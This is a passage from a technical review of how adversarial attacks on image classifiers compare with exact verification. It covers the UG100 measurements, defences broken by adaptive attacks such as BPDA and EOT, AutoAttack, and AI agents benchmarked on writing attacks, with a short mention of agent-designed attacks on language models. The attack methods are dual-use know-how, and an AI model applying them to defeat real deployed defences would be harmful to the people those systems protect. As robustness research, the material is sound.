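| Adversarially trained | $\ell_1$ | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues disregard the row with six finished searches. They take the other rows as support for the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

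The attack did worse in many individual searches, where the exact distance was 30% or 40% below the attack's because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image a small step towards the true nearest adversarial example, gradient descent found that example, but random first steps did not help much. This weakens the evidence Mądry and colleagues drew from the tightly clustered results of random restarts, because all the restarts can miss the same nearby example. If the attack did badly on an image for one wrong class, it also tended to do badly for others. For one image of a nine, the exact distances were 21% to 47% below the attack's.

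The attack was much better at comparing the two networks. In the 35 $\ell_\infty$ searches that Reluplex finished on both, adversarial training raised the mean exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean attack distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack alone would have given nearly the right improvement, because its relative error was about the same on both networks. In 7 of the 35 searches, however, adversarial training reduced the exact distance, by 12.8% on average. That is no bigger than the attack's typical error, so attack distances alone could not have established the reduction.

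The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this work as the first serious calculation of exact robustness, but says the solver makes the method too slow for large networks.

### The UG100 measurements

Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison and published all the adversarial examples as a dataset called UG100. They drew test images evenly from the ten classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. After they removed images on which the solver crashed, 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images remained. For each dataset they built three small architectures and trained each in three ways: with standard training, with adversarial training using PGD, and with adversarial training plus an extra penalty and pruning that make the network easier for a solver to analyze. They call the third method ReLU training.

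Seven heuristic attacks ran on every image, all in the $\ell_\infty$ norm:

- PGD and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), a close relative of it
- the fast gradient method, which takes a single gradient step
- DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the boundary that this predicts
- the Carlini & Wagner attack
- the Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified point and follows the boundary towards the original image
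- uniform random noise

For attacks that need a budget, Marro and Lombardi shrank the budget in stages and then refined it by binary search. They kept the nearest adversarial example that any of the seven attacks found. They ran the attacks with "strong" settings, which allow thousands of steps, and with faster "balanced" settings, which mostly allow 100 or 200.

The exact distances came from MIPVerify, the mixed-integer solver by Tjeng and colleagues. It tracks the distance to the nearest adversarial example found so far and a proven lower bound on the true distance, and it stops when the two agree. Marro and Lombardi required agreement to within about 0.00001. The 2017 study's tolerance was 0.001, which is a hundred times looser and more than 2% of the distances on the ordinary network.

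| | MNIST, strong | MNIST, balanced | CIFAR-10, strong | CIFAR-10, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean overestimate | 4.09% | 4.65% | 2.21% | 2.04% |
| Share within 1/255 of the exact distance | 79.8% | 77.8% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| Mean R² | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

R² is the share of the variation in exact distances that a straight-line fit on attack distances accounts for. A value of 1 would mean that the exact distance could be calculated from the attack distance without error.

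The strong attacks, the solver and the test runs together used the 45,000 core-hours mentioned earlier, while the balanced attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer with a modest graphics card, or roughly 0.7 seconds per image-network pair.

The share of attack estimates within 1/255 (0.0039), one brightness step, can make attacks look more accurate than they are on CIFAR-10, because the true distances are small. On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that Marro and Lombardi plot, the distances only go up to about 0.03. For an image with a true distance of 0.01, an attack's estimate could be 39% too high and still count as within one step.

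The averages also conceal differences between networks. These are the mean overestimates with strong settings:

| Architecture | Parameters | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | ReLU training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 79,510 | 1.51% | 2.48% | 2.14% |
| MNIST B | 2,674 | 3.38% | 4.34% | 4.80% |
| MNIST C | 3,098 | 4.52% | 8.76% | 4.84% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 1.62% | 4.42% | 0.26% |
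| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 1.44% | 3.17% | 1.38% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 2.11% | 3.10% | 2.35% |

For all six architectures, the attacks were less accurate on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. This matters because people most want to measure the robustness of adversarially trained networks. On MNIST C with adversarial training, fewer than half of the distances the attacks found were within one brightness step of the exact distances.

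### The pool matters more than the time

No single attack came as close to the true distance as the pool did. With strong settings, PGD alone overestimated the distance by 11.0% on MNIST and 19.4% on CIFAR-10. DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10, where it overestimated by 6.1%, but its estimate on MNIST was 21.6% too high. The fast gradient method was off by 44.4% on MNIST and 31.8% on CIFAR-10.

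An attack that performs poorly on its own can still improve a pool of attacks. On MNIST, distances from the Brendel & Bethge attack correlated less closely with the exact distances than those from any other attack except the fast gradient method and random noise. Yet removing it from the pool increased the overestimate the most, from 4.09% to 6.76%. Presumably it helps because it approaches the decision boundary from the far side and so avoids getting stuck where the other attacks do. Removing the fast gradient method and random noise had almost no effect.

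A pool of three attacks (BIM, Brendel & Bethge, and Carlini & Wagner) reached an R² of 0.988 on MNIST with strong settings and 0.993 on CIFAR-10 with balanced settings, but only 0.935 on CIFAR-10 with strong settings. Marro and Lombardi conclude that the choice of attacks matters more than their number. They needed exact distances to compare the pools, so someone without those distances can't tell which three attacks to pick.

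More computation did not reliably help either. On CIFAR-10, the strong pool was slightly worse than the balanced one. Strong settings gave Brendel & Bethge 25 times as many steps but a learning rate one hundredth as large, and its average overestimate rose from 51% to 509%. BIM with strong settings found no adversarial example for 8% of the CIFAR-10 images. In both cases, the steps were probably too small for the attack to make enough progress. If an evaluator increases the number of steps and the result doesn't change, the attack may be badly tuned.

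### Correcting the overestimate

An attack can be used to decide whether an input is robust at ε even if the distance h it finds isn't close to d\*, as long as its error is predictable. Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack that always overestimated d\* by 10% would be nearly as useful as an exact one, since one could divide the error out. They propose estimating d\* from h with a straight line, $b=\alpha_1 h+\alpha_0$, and comparing b with ε.

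An ordinary fit would put b above the true distance about half the time. Quantile regression lets the user choose how often that happens. Given inputs with known exact distances, it picks the line that minimises

$$\sum_i \rho_q\big(d^*_i-b_i\big),\qquad \rho_q(u)=\begin{cases} q\,u & u\ge 0\\ (q-1)\,u & u<0\end{cases}$$

With q = 0.01, an overestimate carries 99 times the penalty of an underestimate of the same size, so about 1% of the true distances lie below the fitted line. A check based on this line rarely accepts a fragile input but often flags a robust one. Setting q = 0.99 reverses this trade-off.

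The simplest correction divides by the average overestimate. Suppose an attack finds an adversarial example at 0.0325 and the budget is 8/255, or 0.0314. The found distance exceeds the budget, so the uncorrected check accepts the input. Dividing by 1.04 gives 0.03125, which is below the budget, so the corrected check flags it. Which answer is right depends on the true distance, as these invented cases show:

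| Found distance | True distance | True state at 8/255 | Uncorrected check | Check after dividing by 1.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0325 | 0.0325 | robust | accepts | flags, wrongly |
| 0.0325 | 0.0310 | not robust | accepts, wrongly | flags |
| 0.0350 | 0.0310 | not robust | accepts, wrongly | accepts, wrongly |

The uncorrected check never flags a robust input, but the corrected one can, as in the top row, because it relies on an average instead of an adversarial example. However, the corrected check catches some fragile inputs that the attack missed, though not those on which the attack was off by much more than usual, as in the bottom row.

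Marro and Lombardi tested the quantile method by fitting the line on four fifths of the inputs and checking it on the remaining fifth, in rotation. At the 1% setting, the method worked well in 35 of the 36 combinations of network and attack settings, with between 0.91% and 1.30% of true distances falling below the line. In the remaining combination, the share was 4.14% and varied widely between rotations.

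At the 99% setting the results were worse. For MNIST A with adversarial training and strong attacks, the true distance was at or below the estimate for only 89.84% of the inputs, instead of the 99% the user had requested. A check could wrongly flag the remaining inputs, so the shortfall affects false alarms more than security. It probably occurs because the attacks find the exact distance for many inputs. The true distances for these inputs lie along the line b = h, so a tiny shift of the fitted line moves many of them from one side to the other. The uncorrected distance h avoids this problem because it is never below the true distance.

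Fitting the line also requires exact distances for the same network. If a solver can handle the network, an operator could save time by computing these distances once for a sample of inputs and running only the attack afterwards. For a network too large for any solver, the operator would have to use a correction fitted on a smaller one, and in UG100 the average overestimate ranged from 0.26% to 8.76% even among tiny networks.

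### How much the averages prove

The averages leave out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver failed to prove the optimum, and these may well differ from the rest. In the 2017 study, the solver mostly finished where the boundary was close. The mean attack distance on the ordinary network was 0.042 for the finished $\ell_\infty$ searches and 0.063 for all 90, which implies about 0.078 for the unfinished ones.

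Leaving out images without a proven optimum could matter a great deal for some networks. For CIFAR-10 B with ordinary training, the 1.44% overestimate covers only the 56% of images with a proven optimum. If the att distances were 10% too high on the others, the average overestimate across all images would be about 5%. But the solver proved every optimum for all three CIFAR-10 C networks, and the attack distances were still only 2% to 3% too high. So the selection of images does not fully explain the good results, though CIFAR-10 C is the smallest architecture in the study.

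The networks' small size is a harder problem, since none has more than two hidden layers. The CIFAR-10 networks classify only 32% to 56% of the images correctly, far below the state of the art. Within this range, the attacks did no worse on bigger networks, and on MNIST their errors were smallest on the largest architecture. But gradients have few ways to become unreliable in networks with two hidden layers, and Marro and Lombardi say that the results may not hold for other data or other defended models.

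Estimates with a high R² can also have errors large enough to matter. For a straight-line fit, the typical error is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the standard deviation of the true distances. At an R² of 0.992, that is about 9% of the standard deviation. If the true distances had a standard deviation of 0.015, the typical error would be 0.0013, around 4% of a budget of 8/255. An error of this size is harmless for inputs far from the budget but makes the verdict unreliable for those close to it. A high R² doesn't even require estimates close to the true distance. On CIFAR-10, random noise overestimated the distance by 1,207% on average and still achieved an R² of 0.910.

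The averages also describe ordinary test images, not the inputs an adversary would pick. The correlated errors in the 2017 study suggest where an adversary could look, since an attack that fails badly on an image for one class is likely to fail on it for several. Random restarts would not necessarily protect a defender who relies on the attack, as in the heuristic version of Counter-Attack.

### Are attack-based bounds too loose?

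Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) are much harsher in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, writing that upper bounds from attacks are "too loose to provide a meaningful robustness assessment". They blame approximations and simplifications in the attacks' optimisation. They offer no measurements for this. They also state, mistakenly, that inputs outside such a bound will fail. An adversarial example shows only that one input at its distance fails.

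The UG100 results contradict the verdict for a good pool of attacks on small networks, where the bounds were only a few per cent too high. The verdict is easier to defend for a single weak attack, since the fast gradient method's bound was 44% too high on MNIST. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) has the more practical aim of finding attacks that give reasonably tight upper bounds on robust accuracy with little computation.

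The exact comparisons also suggest whether attacks or certificates account for more of the gap between them. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports inputs that PGD does not break and that are not certified by semidefinite programming either, an optimisation method that gives tighter bounds than linear programming but takes longer. On UG100's MNIST networks, the distances found by PGD alone were 11% too high. The linear-programming study described earlier found PGD distances 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius on ordinarily and adversarially trained MNIST networks. If PGD was about as accurate there, the certificates account for most of the gap. This is an inference, because the networks were different.

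### Robustness distributions

More recent work uses complete verifiers to study how d\* varies across a set of inputs. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that robust accuracy at a single ε hides too much. Two networks can have the same robust accuracy at ε even if most inputs to one are robust only slightly beyond ε and most inputs to the other are robust far beyond it. The researchers therefore estimate a "critical ε" for each input, the largest budget at which the verifier can prove the prediction correct. They run the verifier with several budgets in parallel, and when one run finishes, they cancel any others whose results it already implies.

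For 11 of 12 widely used MNIST networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most of the adversarially trained networks did not fit this distribution. The attack errors in UG100 and the 2017 study were far from uniform, so their effect on such a curve would not be just a shift. A uniform error, such as overestimating every distance by 4%, would add the same constant to every logarithm and move the curve without changing its shape.

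Errors that vary between inputs do the most harm at the lower end of the distribution, where the fragile inputs are. Attacks can only overestimate the true distance, so a large error moves a fragile input out of that end and makes the network look safer. If an evaluator used attack distances to estimate a low quantile, such as the distance that 99% of inputs exceed, the attack's errors could only raise the estimate. A confidence interval that allows only for sampling error would not account for these errors.

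Comparing attacks with critical ε values can make the attacks look less accurate than they are, because Bosman and colleagues test only a discrete set of budgets. If the budgets were 0.002 apart and the true distance was 0.031, the critical ε would be 0.030. A perfect attack would then appear to overestimate the distance by 3%, which is about as large as the error measured in UG100. Timeouts widen the difference further. The same research group has prepared a study of attack-based upper bounds for these distributions, and ADA-research's *Robustness-Estimation-Experiments* provides the study's MNIST networks and scripts.

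Larger networks remain difficult to verify. Bosman and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2024, but complete verification still required too much computation to produce dependable distributions for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

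## Why can a network survive an attack without being robust?

On the small networks of UG100, a good pool of attacks overestimated the true distance by only a few per cent. Attacks on networks with a purpose-built defence have gone wrong on a much larger scale. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the size of the error the network's obscurity to an attack. In terms of accuracy, it is

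$$\text{obscurity}(a)=\text{accuracy under attack } a-\text{robust accuracy}$$

The robust accuracy of a large network is usually unknown, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on the obscurity to a weaker one. If attack a leaves 75% accuracy and attack b leaves 10%, the robust accuracy is at most 10%, so the obscurity to a is at least 65 percentage points.

### Defences that fell to better attacks

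*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers just accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust against attackers who know the whole network. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions the same year with different attacks.

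Researchers then began to test their defences more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they selected. The table shows eight cases from the three studies, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets between 2/255 and 8/255.

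| Defence | Main reason the earlier attack failed | Accuracy under earlier attack | Accuracy under better attack | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | no gradient | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | vanishing gradient | 75% | under 10% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Guided denoiser | attack computed on a different network | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | randomness | 36% | under 1% | Uesato and colleagues |
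| k-winners-take-all | misleading gradient | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Max-Mahalanobis training | saturated loss | 24% | under 0.5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Diverse ensemble | too few, too small steps | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | unstable code | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |

In its original evaluation, the guided denoiser was tested against adversarial examples computed on the network without it. Uesato and colleagues broke the defense by running ordinary PGD on the denoiser and network together.

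Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. On only 0.2% of images, an attack without gradients succeeded where PGD had failed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust. It adds that the method scales poorly to large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds of change to the input, and lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

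### Gradients that vanish or mislead

On the toy network from the first section, PGD without a random start never leaves the original input 0 because the computed gradient there is zero. It therefore misses the counterexamples just above 0.8 and just below −0.8. A random start solves the problem here because the slope is 1 or −1 at every other point.

The gradient doesn't help an attacker when it is zero almost everywhere. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.67, so a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change the encoding. Athalye and colleagues got around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real network forwards, but replaces the step that has zero gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Against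 Goodfellow's staircase, which rounds the input to 255 levels, the attacker could compute the gradient as if the staircase weren't there.

Thermometer encoding had also been combined with adversarial training, and the reported accuracy under attack was 80%. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves on its own. The training had used the same weak attack as the evaluation, so the network had never learned to resist a stronger one.

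Gradients can also vanish in a long computation. PixelDefend adjusts the image many times before classifying it, to make it more likely under a model of ordinary images, and a gradient that passes back through all these adjustments becomes useless. Uesato and colleagues avoided gradients by using SPSA, a method that compares the loss J at two points on opposite sides of x:

$$g=\frac{J(x+\delta v)-J(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v$$

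Here v is a random direction whose entries are all 1 or −1, and the attack averages g over many such directions. Because δ is a finite distance, the two points can lie on different steps of a staircase, so the estimate can be nonzero even where the gradient is zero. But SPSA can still give an estimate of zero, as it does on the toy network at 0, where the margin is the same at δ and −δ. Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend with BPDA instead and reduced its accuracy to 9%, so there is evidence from two quite different methods that it offers little protection.

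The k-winners-take-all defence sets all but the k largest values in a layer to zero. The network still has a gradient, but it doesn't give the attacker a useful direction. Tiny changes to the image alter which values survive, so the loss jumps from one plateau to another, and a gradient describes only the plateau where the attacker computed it. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated strongly and adversarial examples seemed to turn up by chance. They then broke the defence by averaging over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps, which took about two million evaluations per image.

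### A saturated loss

Attacks often maximise the cross-entropy loss, the one most classifiers minimise in training. With two classes and a margin m in favour of the correct one, the loss and its slope are

$$L=\ln(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \frac{dL}{dm}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Suppose someone multiplies the toy network's scores by 200. Every input keeps its class, and the distance to the decision boundary is still 0.8. But at x = 0.1 the margin rises from 0.7 to 140, and the slope of the loss is about $10^{-61}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD stays at 0.1. An attack that reduces the margin directly avoids this problem, because the margin's slope has not shrunk.

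Tramèr and colleagues found such widely separated scores in a network with Max-Mahalanobis training, which assigns each class a fixed centre and classifies an input by the nearest one. The top score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing all scores by a positive constant lowered the accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. This division doesn't change how the network classifies any input, so the drop showed that the original attack had missed some adversarial examples. An attack that minimised the distance to each wrong class's centre in turn found nearly all the rest.

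### Too few steps, restarts or kinds of attack

On the unscaled toy network, PGD with a step size of 0.25 needs three steps to move the input from 0.1 across the boundary. An evaluator who allows only two steps would report the input as robust.

The diverse ensemble, a group of networks trained to disagree in their second choices, benefited from the same mistake. Its inventors ran PGD for ten steps of ε/10 each. Ten such steps can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of its range only if they all go the same way. From a random start on the wrong side, they can't reach the far edge at all. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages:

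| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel & Bethge repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Running projected gradient descent (PGD) for more than 250 steps made no difference, so it seemed to have converged, yet the images that survived it all had adversarial examples. As in UG100, adding an attack that approaches the decision boundary from the misclassified side helped.

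Restarts can also miss adversarial examples. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) describes an attack that uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each of a huge number of regions. Finding the nearest point on the decision boundary within one region is a convex problem, which a solver can handle. The attack picks a random point near the best adversarial example so far, solves this problem in the region containing that point, and repeats the process for up to 500 regions per starting point.

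They tested it on a small MNIST network trained for provable robustness in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but measured robustness in the $\ell_2$ norm. At a budget of 2.0, PGD with 10,000 restarts left 27.0% accuracy on the first 500 test images, and the new attack left 4.8%. Anyone comparing a certificate with the PGD figure would have found a gap of at least 22 percentage points and might have blamed the verifier, although at least that much of the gap came from PGD missing adversarial examples.

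The same paper contains a larger gap, for an MNIST network with $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training:

| $\ell_2$ budget | PGD, one start | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Region-by-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

Both gaps come from networks trained against one norm and attacked in another, where gradient attacks did especially badly. PGD came closer on a CIFAR-10 network with 2.9 million units, where with 1,000 restarts it was never more than 3 points worse than the new attack. The new attack is also slow, taking 150 hours for 500 images on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, while PGD with 10,000 restarts took 18 hours for each budget.

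### Randomness and faulty code

A randomised defence makes a fresh random choice each time it runs, such as how to resize and pad the image. A gradient computed for one choice may be wrong for the next. The usual answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$ at every step:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[L(f_r(x))]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x))$$

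Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing as a defense, had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out using expectation over transformation (EOT) and reduced the defended network's accuracy to zero.

An attack on a randomised defence can fail because it averages at the wrong stage. One such defence blends each input with randomly chosen images. Its original evaluation produced several adversarial examples, each ineffective, and averaged them. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran PGD through the whole blending procedure, with fresh images at every step. Accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% the same network scored without the defence.

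Randomness also makes it less clear what counts as a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier whose randomness made it misclassify even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, an attacker who submits the same image 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one error. Evaluators of a random defence therefore have to state how many attempts the attacker gets. Athalye and colleagues chose a rule that favours the defender. For random resizing, they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

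Sometimes an attack fails because of how the code is written. The error-correcting defence combines many networks that each answer a different yes-or-no question about the image. Its code applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and then another logarithm, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and used a margin loss, and accuracy under attack fell below 20%. They then targeted each wrong class separately, with five starts each, and accepted any adversarial example that PGD passed on the way. A program that checks only PGD's final point can discard a successful example.

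The defence's own paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, which is too high to be the network's robust accuracy. An attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the network must then give them all the same class. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 10% at that budget.

### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

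Many of these mistakes come from badly chosen settings, and AutoAttack tries to remove the choice. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published it in 2020 as a fixed attack pool with four members:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that reduces its own step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far
- APGD with a loss that is insensitive to the scale of the scores
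- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that repeatedly treats the decision boundary as linear and stays close to the original image
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients

The second loss is the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 10, 4 and 0, with the first class correct, the result is −6/10 = −0.6. Multiplying the scores by 200 leaves it at −0.6, so the saturation in the toy example would not occur.

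AutoAttack deals well with poor step sizes and inflated scores, and Square Attack, one of its four attacks, catches some cases of gradient masking. But AutoAttack can't rule out that something specific to a defence blocks all four attacks, and its standard version isn't designed for randomised defences or for detectors that reject suspicious inputs. Because it never changes, researchers can also end up selecting defences that happen to resist it.

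Adaptive attacks are meant to overcome such obstacles. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is completely specified, with full knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the stated limits. One detector, for example, added noise to each input and rejected it if the scores changed in an unusual way. Its inventors claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD produces unusually confident errors, while attacks that look for the smallest change end up unusually close to the decision boundary. They instead made the altered image's scores match those of a real image from another class. The simpler version of the detector then caught 17% of the altered images, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

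A successful adaptive attack shows that a network isn't robust, but an attack can fail because its designer lacked skill or put in too little effort. Most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined had survived adaptive attacks by their own inventors, many of whom had simply reused an attack that broke an earlier defence.

### Testing the attack itself

An evaluator can also look for signs that the attack is failing. Athalye and colleagues list five:

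- A single gradient step works better than many steps.
- An attack without access to the network's internals beats one with full access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

PGD getting stuck at 0 on the toy network illustrates the last three reasons. PGD fails at any budget, but a random point within a budget of 1 has a 20% chance of being an adversarial example, so trying 20 random points would find one almost 99% of the time.

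These signs can expose a bad attack, but a bad attack may also show none of them. In the MNIST table above, the network's accuracy under PGD with 10,000 restarts falls steadily as the budget grows, as it should under a good attack, but at a budget of 2.0 it is still 50 points too high. The large difference between the results with one start and with 10,000 is a better clue, because it suggests that more restarts might find more adversarial examples.

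*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, by Zimmermann and colleagues, proposes a more direct test, in which the evaluator plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it. The evaluator keeps the network's earlier layers but replaces the last one with a new two-class layer. This layer puts the original input in one class and at least one chosen point within the budget in the other, so an adversarial example certainly exists. If the attack often misses it, the attack is too weak. The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke the defences passed. (Researchers test verifiers with hidden counterexamples in a similar way.)

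The toy network can illustrate this if we keep its two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and replace the margin with 0.95 − ReLU(x). The point x = 1 is then a planted adversarial example for the input 0 at a budget of 1. PGD started exactly at 0 again doesn't move, so it correctly fails the test. With one random start, it succeeds only half the time, because the new margin is flat for negative x. On the original network, one random start is enough given sufficient steps, so the test can be harder than the real task.

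An adversarial example that an evaluator plants to test an attack can be easier to find than those in the original network. Gradients may lead the attack to the planted example but not to the real ones, which may be hidden behind a layer that the evaluator removed for the test, or lie where gradients don't reach. Passing the test shows that the attack isn't broken in general, but the original network may still have adversarial examples that the attack misses.

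### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own. Two of them later helped create *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures how well AI agents design such attacks. It contains 51 implementations of image defences from published research code, plus 24 more that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it can alter the images within the budget so that accuracy falls below half of the accuracy on the unaltered images.

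The agent works in four stages: it gets the defence to run as a function from images to scores, makes that function differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and extends this to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 research defences, so 29 of its 40 failures came before it tried an attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences that used an outdated version of TensorFlow. When the gradients existed but were misleading, the agent never found the right fix. In one case it replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented one that summed the pixels.

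In the later conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the teaching exercises. The best combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Agents have improved a great deal since these mid-2025 models, so the scores are better read as a minimum for what is possible now. A score of 100% may not be attainable, because some of the defences may be robust enough to stay above the halfway mark.

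More recently, in *Claudini* (2026), agents with access to a library of existing attacks on language models designed new ones that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods. They did much worse without the library, so they seem to build heavily on known ideas. Known ideas may be enough to break image defences too, since Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques to break all thirteen they studied. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which broke 12 defences of language models, recommends that a thorough evaluation also include human attackers.

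Automation makes a first adaptive attack very cheap. In the earlier version of the benchmark, the language model cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, and a run took roughly 20 to 45 minutes on one graphics card. Researchers now have little excuse for publishing a defence without such a test. The higher scores on the teaching exercises also suggest that researchers can make evaluation easier by releasing clean, up-to-date code. But some attacks will still need a lot of computation whoever writes them. The attack on k-winners-take-all, for example, uses two million evaluations per image.

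A successful attack by an agent is as good evidence as one by an expert, because anyone can check it by running the network on the altered images. A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the agent usually breaks the defences that can be broken. Suppose that 90% of new defences are breakable and that an agent breaks 40% of those. If it fails on a new defence, the probability that the defence is breakable falls only from 90% to 84%. If the agent broke 95% of the breakable defences instead, that probability would fall to 31%.

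## How do verifiers use attacks?

A verifier can first run an attack to search for an input that violates the property. If the attack finds one, the verifier returns it and stops. Otherwise, the verifier looks for a proof, which doesn't depend on the attack having failed. A weak attack therefore makes verification slower but can't lead to a false certificate.

### Attack first, then bound and split

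Modern verifiers typically go through these steps:

1. Run an attack such as PGD, and stop if it finds a counterexample.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole norm ball, and stop with a proof if it is positive for every rival class.
3. Otherwise split the problem into parts, compute a bound for each part, and drop the parts whose bound is positive.
4. Keep splitting the other parts until none remain (a proof), a counterexample turns up, or time runs out.

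The last two steps are called branch and bound. The attack comes first because it is quick. If an attack takes one second and the remaining steps take 100, running the attack first saves time on average when it succeeds on more than 1% of inputs.

Verifiers differ in how they search for counterexamples. The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) runs a gradient attack repeatedly on each property with many different settings. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes a verifier that gets candidate counterexamples from its bound computation. It computes a lower bound using a simplified version of the network, then runs the real network on the input that gives the simplified version its lowest value. If the class changes, that input is a counterexample.

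Verifiers can also try faster proof methods before slower ones. In an MNIST example from *Cascading Robustness Verification*, a fast linear-programming verifier certified 14% of the inputs, and a slower semidefinite one certified 22% on its own. Running the slower one only on the inputs the fast one left undecided brought the total to 36% and cut the time from 156 minutes to 72. The combination certified more inputs than the slower verifier alone partly because the slower one fails to converge on some inputs. Attacks had shown that at most 48% of the inputs could be robust, so 12% remained undecided.

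### One split on the small network

For the toy network's margin, 0.8 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), interval bounds certified a radius of only 0.4, half the true distance. Now split the range [−r, r] at zero. For x between 0 and r, ReLU(−x) is zero and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and r, so

$$m(x)\ \ge\ 0.8-r-0=0.8-r$$

The other half gives the same bound by symmetry. Both bounds are positive for every r below 0.8, so one split raises the certified radius from 0.4 to 0.8, the exact distance.

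The next table follows the whole procedure at three budgets, with PGD again stuck at 0 for lack of a random start.

| Budget | PGD from 0 | Bound on the whole range | Bound on each half | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | finds nothing | 0.20 | not needed | proved |
| 0.60 | finds nothing | −0.40 | 0.20 | proved |
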